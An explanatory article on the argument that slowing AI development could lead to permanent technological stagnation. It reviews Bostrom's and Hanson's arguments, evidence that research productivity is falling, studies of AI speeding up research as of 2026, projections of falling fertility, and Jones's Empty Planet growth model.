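# Permanent technological stagnation as a cost of slowing frontier technology

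## What permanent stagnation means and how a slowdown could cause it

Permanent technological stagnation is a possible future in which humanity survives but never comes near the level of technology it could have reached. Some writers argue that a deliberate slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it. They reason that because birth rates are falling and new ideas are getting harder to find, a society that holds AI back for safety may later lack the people and means to resume progress. A delay planned to last a few years would then become permanent, and everything that further progress could have brought would be lost.

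A slowdown here means any deliberate measure that delays a technology, whether a licensing rule, a company's own restraint or an international ban. A pause is a slowdown that halts some of the work and is meant to be temporary.

### Bostrom's definitions

Most of the vocabulary for permanent stagnation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It sorted these disasters into four types. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but can never become a far more capable "posthuman" civilization. In a shriek, such a civilization arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arises and then gradually loses what people value.

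A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced the crunch with permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that could feasibly be reached. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds.

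Two details of the definition matter for AI. A civilization counts as mature if it could quickly build these things whenever it chose to, so a society that had mastered superintelligent AI and declined to use it would probably not be stagnant. And "humanity" covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. A future in which machines displace people and go on to master nature is therefore not stagnation, though it may be a disaster of another class. Bostrom distinguishes four:

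- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had, and cannot put this right. One example is a rich world of machines that have no conscious experience.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

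All four are existential catastrophes under this scheme, so a world that is safe and tolerable but permanently limited falls into the same category as extinction. This is why people who worry about extinction take the stagnation argument seriously.

Stagnation can take three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In a recurrent collapse, it repeatedly falls and rebuilds without ever reaching technological maturity. On a plateau, technology levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level, without a collapse. A slowdown of AI would most directly risk a plateau.

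Bostrom did not think a plateau was close, and wrote in 2013 that rapid social and technological change made it look less imminent. His example was a stable global regime that blocks further change, perhaps using ubiquitous surveillance and behavior-altering drugs to stay in power. In his 2002 paper, he had imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement blocking change. He also noted there that progress has stalled or reversed in many places for long periods, and that many regions still struggle to build institutions that support growth. He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang, but added that crunches would need a closer look if development slowed substantially. Falling birth rates played almost no part in this assessment, and "gradual loss of human fertility" appears only in a list of hazards too unlikely to wipe humanity out.

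In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black, meaning a technology that lets almost anyone cause immense destruction. Global coordination might prevent such a technology from being invented. But he concedes that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population would create another existential risk, that of permanent stagnation under a repressive regime.

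### A chain of four claims

A compact version of the newer argument, which relies on population and needs no tyrant, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* Hanson reasons that the world finds innovations roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. Population will peak in perhaps thirty years and then fall. Innovation would then "grind to a halt", possibly for many centuries. Human-level AI, if cheap enough, could replace the missing workers and keep the economy growing, and policies that slow AI on purpose make it harder to get there in time. Add the worry that pauses do not end when they should, and the whole argument comes to four claims:

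1. A slowdown lasts much longer than the people who impose it intend.
2. Other sources of progress fade in the meantime, because there are fewer researchers and ideas are harder to find.
3. Progress cannot restart later.
4. The resulting world is far worse than the one humanity gave up.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true, and different evidence bears on each. Someone who gives each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together a chance of about 6 percent.

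The latest statement of the worry about pauses is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which lists ways a pause in AI could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Another is that governments keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. The paper argues that because people often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, those in charge could postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the chosen date arrives. Repeated delay can happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time. If the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very sick, each generation may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

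Bostrom expects competition among several developers to prevent such endless postponement in most cases, so the danger depends on the kind of pause. A company that uses its lead for extra safety work has to stop waiting once a rival catches up, but a government moratorium has no such limit. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because it leaves no place where the work could continue. This is a dilemma for advocates of a pause, because a ban with gaps may move AI development to the least cooperative states, and closing those gaps raises the risk that the ban never ends.

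If the slowdown lasts longer than planned, whether that matters depends on what else is driving progress. The pace of technological progress is the product of research effort and research productivity, which is the growth that a given amount of effort yields. Falling productivity is not enough to stop progress for good. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) considers the possibility that advanced technology might be too difficult to develop, and answers that if the difficulty consists of many steps, each feasible by itself, it shows only that development will take a long time.

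A shrinking population weakens that answer. If the number of researchers halves every 60 years, as Hanson calculates for a population with 1.48 births per woman, then all future research adds up to about 87 years of work at the starting level, no matter how much time passes. The argument therefore depends more on the decline in population than on the rising difficulty of ideas. The rate of decline also determines how long a slowdown must last to do lasting damage. At Hanson's rate, the research workforce would shrink by about a tenth during a ten-year pause and by about nine-tenths during a two-century pause.

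This reasoning assumes that innovation falls in proportion to population. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, another of Hanson's posts, claims that an economy that has fallen to some percentage of its peak will innovate at no more than that percentage of its peak rate. One reader of Hanson's earlier argument replied that history ran more the other way, with innovation making population growth possible, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. The effect also depends on the scope of the slowdown. If only the training of stronger AI models stopped, existing models would still be used in laboratories, where they could make up for some of the missing researchers. A ban on AI research tools themselves would remove that help.

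The claim that progress cannot restart is the hardest to establish, because it has to hold forever. If a pause ended while the chip factories were still running and the researchers were still in their jobs, work would resume within months. For a halt to be permanent, either the pause must never end or society must have lost the capacity to restart the work. *The Future of Humanity* describes what a lasting refusal would require. Enough people must come to oppose technological development to overcome a process that now looks unstoppable. Their refusal must reach every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Whatever maintains it, such as mind control or total surveillance, must not change human life so deeply that it produces a posthuman condition.

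Stagnation through lost capacity avoids some of these hurdles because nobody has to enforce it. But it would be permanent only if something prevented recovery, and Hanson's forecast includes a recovery. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the global population falls for several centuries and then rises again through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, who suffer little from the absence of innovation. Hanson expects these groups to discard many present-day values and inventions, so the civilization would be a different one, but it would be growing again. Bostrom also expects long plateaus to end eventually.

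How bad permanent stagnation would be depends on whose lives count. By Bostrom's figures, an Earth that stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people would hold about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, or roughly 10¹⁸ years of human life. If humanity settled the accessible universe, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years. If stagnation lasted as long as the planet, humanity would therefore lose all but one part in ten quadrillion of the life that was possible. On the impersonal view, the possible lives of future people count, so this is almost as great a loss as extinction. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for its effect on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the only loss is the medicine and wealth those people would have gained.

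The future that humanity gave up also had dangers. Bostrom defines stagnation in purely descriptive terms and says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad on balance, because it could prevent a worse one. A plateau might be such a case if it prevented an AI catastrophe, meaning extinction or irreversible loss of human control caused by AI.

### Slower growth, long delay and permanent halt

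Much of the debate conflates three outcomes that would do very different amounts of harm. The first is slower growth, in which technology and the economy keep improving at a lower rate. According to Hanson, the world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, or grown roughly 3 percent a year. At 1 percent, it would double about every 70 years. People would be much poorer than they might have been, but progress would continue.

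A long delay means that humanity gets to the same place later, after a period in which little or nothing improves. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, analyzes the reverse case, in which progress comes sooner, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He draws quality of life as a rising curve and asks what happens if the whole curve moves a year earlier. The answer depends on what ends humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out, humanity gains an extra year at the highest level. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year of life at today's level. A delay is therefore a loss in the first case and may be a gain in the second.

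In a permanent halt, the curve flattens and never rises again. Ord says the analysis does not cover this case, since progress may well be better than stasis, and if progress is fragile it needs protection. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Speeding up development*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar distinction in 2013 between speeding up development and changing its trajectory. A delay is the reverse of a speed-up, whereas a permanent halt changes the trajectory.

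The moral views already described disagree most sharply about delay. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" when set against the whole future. Yet the 2002 paper observes that if what matters is the people now alive, a smooth transition to a far better world eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it came. Whether a century's wait is trivial or close to a total loss depends on the moral view, so anyone who treats "very long" and "permanent" as the same thing has to say which view they are relying on.

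Some well-known positions seem to involve long delays rather than permanent stagnation. Hanson's "great innovation pause" is a delay of centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, call for a treaty of unlimited duration against building it, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building it eventually, after a presumably very long wait. A participant in *Deconfusing pauses*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it."

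### Existential-risk studies and progress studies

Two groups of writers have done most to shape this debate. The first works in existential-risk studies, the field that researches threats to humanity's whole future and how to reduce them. Bostrom's papers helped found the field, and many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. *Progress studies vs longtermist EA*, an insider's summary on the movement's forum, says that permanent stagnation would count as an existential risk but that people in the field worry more about catastrophes from new technology, such as engineered pandemics or AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. They tend to expect progress to speed up without their help, largely because of AI. They therefore favor "differential progress", which means advancing protective technologies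 and holding back dangerous ones.

Progress studies is a movement of researchers and writers who study the causes of technological and economic progress and seek to speed it up. Its members most fear the "Great Stagnation", the slowdown in growth they see over roughly the past fifty years. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, explains this outlook in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a published exchange with Clara Collier, an effective altruist and magazine editor. He argues that most inventive periods in history soon died out and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He therefore sees progress as fragile and dependent on people who push it forward, and says effective altruists treat it as almost unstoppable. Crawford also says the progress community is more inclined to refuse to put a probability on doom, because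 too much about it is unknown. Collier replies that one can make predictions about a technology that already exists, and that effective altruists want to steer technology at least as much as to restrain it.

The existential-risk and progress-studies communities overlap. Ord, who wrote a standard book on existential risk, also describes himself as "an advocate for progress". Hanson forecasts a centuries-long pause in innovation, an outcome that people in progress studies fear. He was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*. When a reader of the Progress Forum asked for *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, the answer pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had argued that growth can reduce existential risk, both in the progress magazine *Works in Progress* and in a paper with the economist Philip Trammell for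 Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

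## Measurements of research productivity

Economists have found that a given amount of research now yields far less growth than it did two generations ago, and the fear that progress would fade during a long slowdown of AI draws on this finding. They measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the research effort put into it. If a hundred breeders raise the yield of a crop by 2 percent a year, and a later generation needs two hundred breeders for the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved.

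The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth with research effort in the US economy as a whole and in particular industries, products and firms. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. Unlike a count of scientists, this measure accounts for differences in skill and the cost of equipment. For the whole economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital.

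| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% a year | 14 years |
| Density of computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% a year | 10 years |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% a year | 7 years |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969 to 2009 | 5-fold | −6.2% a year | 11 years |
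| New drugs approved in the US | 1970 to 2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% a year | 20 years |

In the aggregate figures, research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of the fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, which grew by 4.3 percent a year. The rest came from growth slowing by a factor of about 1.8.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35 percent a year. That rate barely changed between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. If effort in 1971 is set at 1, productivity that year was 0.35 ÷ 1 = 0.35. By 2014 effort had reached 18, so productivity was 0.35 ÷ 18, or about 0.019. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is a decline of just under 7 percent a year. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by adding researchers as fast as each researcher's contribution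 shrank.

Crop yields grew fairly steadily and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while spending on seed research rose steeply. When only research on better seeds is counted, research productivity fell by between 3 and 10 percent a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Including research on pesticides and herbicides makes the decline smaller for corn, soybeans and wheat, and turns it into a slight gain for cotton.

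Estimates of the decline in research productivity vary most in medicine. Bloom and colleagues counted newly approved drugs. They also estimated the years of life that falling death rates saved for cancer and heart disease patients, and compared these with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on each disease. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by only 0.6 percent a year measured against publications, but by 5.7 percent measured against trials, because the number of trials rose much faster. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial dropped from more than eight to just over one. The productivity of drug research had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but later approvals reduced the total decline to about 5-fold.

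### The idea production function

Economists describe these patterns with an idea production function, an equation that turns researchers and existing knowledge into new knowledge:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers, and the constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If it is 0.75, they produce only 1.68 times as much, because some of their work overlaps. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one require more research.

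Constant growth then needs an ever larger research workforce. For the growth rate to hold steady, N^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If researchers multiply at rate n and technology grows at rate g, this means λn = βg, or

g = λn ÷ β

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to the growth rate of the research workforce, whatever its size. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 for the whole US economy, assuming λ is 1. Keeping technology growing at 1 percent a year would then take 3.1 percent more researchers every year, which means doubling their number about every 22 years. Much of the extra research effort of the twentieth century came from sending a larger share of people to university and into laboratories. That share cannot rise forever, so growth in the research workforce must eventually come from population growth. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why it matters if "ideas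 get harder to find"* that anyone who wants more innovation should think about population rather than try to recapture the culture of a golden age.

Suppose β is 3.1 and the number of researchers stops growing when technology is growing at 1 percent a year. After a century, growth has slowed to about 0.24 percent a year and technology is 58 percent above its starting level, whereas steady 1 percent growth would have nearly tripled it. After a thousand years, technology has about tripled. Progress becomes very slow but never stops, and technology has a ceiling only if the number of researchers keeps shrinking toward zero.

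### Disputes over the measurements

Some critics accept the figures but object to the word "harder". *Must-Read*, a comment published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. By then, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The comment finds it unsurprising that adding another 32 million times the original density takes 25 times as many researchers (the figure in an early draft) as it once took to add one. The estimates of β support this for chips, where β is only about 0.2, so holding the growth rate steady while density doubles takes about 15 percent more researchers. For the whole economy, holding growth steady while technology doubles takes more than eight times as many. Research productivity has fallen at similar yearly rates in both cases because chips improved so much faster. For the stagnation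 argument, β matters more than the yearly decline, and judged by β the broad economy is in much worse shape than chip making.

Accounting for duplication also makes the estimated decline smaller. The 41-fold figure assumes that 23 times the effort should have produced 23 times the growth. If λ is 0.75, it should have produced only about 10.5 times as much, and the decline is about 19-fold, which is still large.

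Measures of output are open to more doubt. Economists compute growth in total factor productivity as the output growth left over after they account for labor and capital. This measure moves with recessions, regulation and the quality of management, and it may miss free or radically new goods. It can also grow because of schooling or better allocation of workers, and dividing that growth by the number of researchers misstates what they achieve. Bloom and colleagues average over decades to remove the business cycle. They also study corn, chips and drugs, partly because yield per acre and transistors per chip can be measured directly.

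*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post from the Progress Forum, accepts that research spending has grown fast while economic growth has been constant at best, but disputes that this is because ideas are getting harder to find. The economist Teresa Fort and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), which follows the patents of US firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patenting. If this is right, the obstacle is how firms and markets use inventions, and policy might remove it. But patents are an imprecise measure of ideas. Firms can file more of them without inventing more, so the data could hide a decline in ideas per researcher.

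Aggregate research productivity has fallen since the 1930s, even though the figures include every new industry that arose in that time. This suggests that moving to new technologies with easy early gains, as engineers moved from steam to electricity, has not made up for falling productivity within older ones. Nor is the decline just a result of society spreading its researchers over more products, because the case studies show that productivity also fell within corn and within chips. Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published in his newsletter What's New Under the Sun, compares Bloom's figures with other research and, as the title indicates, reaches the same conclusion with a qualifier. Young fields can be exceptions for a while. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), a work on digital psychiatry, cites a decline in pharmaceutical output since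 the mid-1990s despite rising budgets, but describes many easy gains still available in digital medicine. AI is currently the largest young field with high research productivity, which is one reason a slowdown there might do more harm than a slowdown elsewhere.

Other evidence comes from citations. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper scores higher when later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and lower when they cite both. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the fall comes from missing data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score, and databases lack the references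 for many old papers. When they removed those papers, most of the decline disappeared. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar distortion in patents, where the data leave out citations to patents from before 1976. Park, Leahey and Funk have since argued that the decline is real.

This dispute matters less for stagnation than its fame suggests. Even in the original results, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew rapidly. That looks much like Bloom's pattern of steady output from a growing input, but citation scores don't provide a growth rate that can be used in the idea production function.

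Explanations of the trend also differ in how reversible they make it. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) challenges the consensus that research productivity is declining globally and notes how quickly that consensus formed. One cause it discusses is the "burden of knowledge", an idea of the economist Benjamin Jones. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so inventors start later, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. Park and colleagues suspected that researchers were drawing on a narrower range of existing knowledge. AI models trained on most of the literature could ease both problems, and such models have come into general use since 2020.

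### What AI has changed by late 2026

METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of AI research inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal benchmark results, computing power, headcount and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

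METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models has wide uncertainty. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores also mostly reward tasks with clear answers, where AI tools are strongest.

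In the idea production function, AI assistance works like extra researchers. A doubled growth rate means that effective N has at least doubled, or risen about 2.5-fold if λ is 0.75. AI research is unusual because it contains a loop, in which a better model raises N and the higher N produces a better model. If the gain in N outweighs the growing difficulty of ideas, growth speeds up even though β is positive. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Nobody knows whether the loop is strong enough to compound, because there is no good estimate of β for AI research.

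Evidence from the rest of science is broader and less dramatic. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

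If a scientist who works 45 hours a week saves seven hours and does the same work in 38, output per hour rises by about 18 percent. Bloom found that research productivity in the US economy fell by 5.1 percent a year, so a gain of that size makes up for a little over three years of decline. This estimate is generous because it relies on scientists' own estimates of the time saved and assumes that saved hours lead to discoveries at the usual rate.

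About 41 percent of the scientists in the survey said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and leaning toward safer questions. Similarly, Peter Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with lab work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

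Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Of those surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that is a forecast. Even a large speed-up in reading and writing has a limited effect on the whole project, because the slower steps still take time. If AI made half of a project's work instantaneous and left the other half untouched, the project would finish only twice as fast.

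AI may also change which questions scientists pursue. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 67.9 million papers and found that scientists who used AI tools published about two-thirds more papers and received about three times as many citations as those who did not, but covered a narrower range of topics. More ambitious scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all of the gain in papers and citations. The narrowing could slow progress in the long run, because crowding onto the same topics means more duplication, which lowers λ in the equation.

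Economy-wide productivity statistics cannot yet show how much AI matters. Productivity in any one year depends as much on hiring, demand and investment as on technology, which is why Bloom and colleagues measured it over decades. Codreanu and colleagues estimate that US output per person has grown roughly 2 percent a year over 150 years, and they name aging populations and government debt as the main threats to that trend. Even a large contribution from AI to research would take years to show up against the trend, because discoveries have to become products before they raise output.

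### A freeze at present capability

If governments banned the training of stronger models at the end of 2026 but let people keep using the existing ones, the feedback loop that Cotra extrapolates would end. Much of the acceleration that METR measured would also lose its use, because it is acceleration in building better models. AI would still help other sciences and ordinary software work, and that help would probably grow for some years as laboratories bought robots, reorganized their work and learned what the models can do.

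A freeze would therefore not return the world to the trend measured before 2020, and the idea production function can be used to estimate how far from that trend it would end up. Suppose existing AI permanently multiplies the effective number of researchers by a factor m, and the human workforce otherwise grows as before. Growth rises at first, by a factor of m if λ is 1. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate drifts back to λn ÷ β, which does not depend on AI. The level of technology stays permanently higher, by a factor of m^(λ/β). With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, doubling effective research leaves technology about 25 percent higher in the long run. An 18 percent gain, roughly equivalent to seven saved hours, leaves it about 6 percent higher, and a tenfold gain about doubles it.

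So a fixed boost makes progress fade later but does not prevent it from fading. Codreanu and colleagues discuss the hope that AI is an "invention of a method of invention", which would bring a lasting increase in growth. If β is above zero, a method that never improves cannot raise growth permanently by itself.

The conclusion changes if the amount of AI labor keeps growing. A freeze on training need not stop the construction of data centers, and a thousand times as many copies of a 2026 model would provide a great deal of research effort that doesn't depend on birth rates. Codreanu and colleagues point to earlier work showing that growth could rise even if AI only lets scientists put more computing capital into research. In the equation, n would then include growth in the number of both human and AI workers. Total research effort could keep rising as long as the world kept building chips,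 even if the human workforce shrank.

Two things limit how far running more copies of a frozen model could prevent stagnation. First, copies cannot replace the experiments, clinical trials and field tests that already slow science, so each additional copy would add less than the last unless robots took over more of the physical work. Second, the model's training ends in 2026, so although users can give it newer papers to read, its training would cover less and less of the frontier. A rule that also capped the number of chips, or limited AI's use in research, would remove this option entirely.

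## Falling fertility and the supply of researchers

If a slowdown capped the research that AI could do, progress would again depend on the number of human researchers, which in the long run depends on births. The United Nations estimates that annual births worldwide peaked in 2014. The population is still growing because the large generations of recent decades are still having children and living longer, but forecasters expect it to peak this century and then shrink.

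### Births now and in the coming centuries

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the rate now typical of that age. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world's rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below replacement fertility, the rate of about 2.1 at which a population holds steady. The United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall.

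More recent estimates are lower. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026. They studied 236 countries and territories and found that fertility had its own downward trend in 219 of them, with none leveling off. Fertility has fallen most steeply in poor and middle-income countries. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) reports that the two economists expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3 percent below the United Nations' projection, which favors the lower estimate.

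For permanent stagnation, whether low fertility lasts matters more than when population peaks. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears have made the fullest case that it will last. Their paper *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) separates the births recorded in a given year from the number of children women have over their lives. Government incentives can change the yearly figure a good deal, because couples have children sooner, while barely changing the lifetime figure. In an earlier essay, *With a Whimper*, they count 27 countries with good records where the lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950. The average has not climbed back to 2 in any of them. They also cite a statistical forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, which gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

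Geruso and Spears dispute the common assumption that births will settle near two per woman once the population stops growing. They argue that couples choose the size of their own family and nobody chooses the average, so nothing pulls it toward two. Weil (2023), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, takes the same view. The record of 27 countries shows that low fertility doesn't correct itself quickly, but it covers only a few decades of births in societies that share much of their recent history, so it is weak evidence about what people will want in the year 2300.

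With two colleagues, Spears and Geruso also worked out what would follow if low fertility did last. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, follow the United Nations' projection to 2100 and then let every country drift toward the same fertility rate. They assume that life expectancy rises to 100. The essay by Geruso and Spears gives these results:

| Long-run births per woman | Where that rate is now typical | Year births fall below 20 million | Year births fall below 10 million |
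|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2235 | 2270 |

About 135 million babies were born in 2022. At 1.2 births per woman, the world's population would fall below a billion by 2340 and halve over the following forty years. At that rate, more than three-quarters of all the people who will ever live would already have been born.

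If fertility rebounded to replacement, the population would stabilize, but at a lower level the longer the rebound took. If the rise to replacement began in 2125, the population would settle at around 8 billion. If it began in 2175, after a period of very low fertility, the population would settle between 2 and 4 billion. Starting from the American rate of 1.66 births per woman, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 percent smaller, and a delay of one generation makes it 19 percent smaller. A stable population of 2 billion would have far fewer researchers than today's, but their number would stop shrinking, so technology would keep advancing slowly and would reach a ceiling only if fertility never rebounded.

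### The Empty Planet result

In *The End of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) proves that technology approaches a ceiling in a model with a shrinking population. He calls this outcome, in which living standards level off while the population shrinks toward zero, the "Empty Planet." The model starts with the idea production function, in which technology A grows at the rate α × N^λ × A^(−β). For simplicity, it assumes that everyone produces some ideas, so N is the whole population. N shrinks at a constant rate η, so after t years N = N₀ × e^(−ηt). Together, these two equations imply the ceiling on A.

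1. Put the shrinking population into the idea production function and multiply both sides by A^β. The left side becomes A^(β−1) × dA/dt, which is the rate at which A^β ÷ β changes. The right side becomes αN₀^λ × e^(−ληt), which no longer contains A.
2. Add up both sides from today to year t. This gives A^β = A₀^β + (βαN₀^λ ÷ λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).
3. Call today's growth rate g. Since g = αN₀^λ × A₀^(−β), replace αN₀^λ with g × A₀^β and divide through by A₀^β. Then (A ÷ A₀)^β = 1 + (βg ÷ λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).
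4. Let time run on. The term e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero, and technology approaches

A* = A₀ × (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

Suppose that technology now grows by 2 percent a year, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. Then βg ÷ λη is 6, and the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level. Technology would reach 1.5 times today's level after fifty years, 1.7 after a century and 1.8 after two. With steady 2 percent growth, it would be more than seven times today's level after a century.

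Jones uses a lower starting growth rate of 1 percent, closer to recent total factor productivity growth in the United States. With the population shrinking by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is then 60 to 90 percent above today's level, depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones also says technology would take 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to the ceiling, but those figures fit a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year. At a 1 percent decline, the same formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

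The ceiling exists even if ideas never get harder to find. With β at zero and the other values as Jones sets them, technology stops at 2.7 times today's level. This is because, as with Hanson's 87 years, all future research adds up to a fixed amount, here a hundred years of work by today's workforce. If ideas do get harder to find, the same amount of research produces less progress. Even if the population shrank by only 0.1 percent a year, the ceiling would be about 3.1 times today's level with β at 3 and λ at 1.

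Jones presents the result as a neglected possibility, not a forecast. He assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall.

### When a late response fails

In the simple version of the model, the population shrinks no matter what anyone does. Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents enjoy having descendants, but raising children takes time away from work. They ignore the ideas that their children will give to everybody else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones chooses the model's parameters so that people spend an eighth of their time raising children and the population shrinks by half a percent a year.

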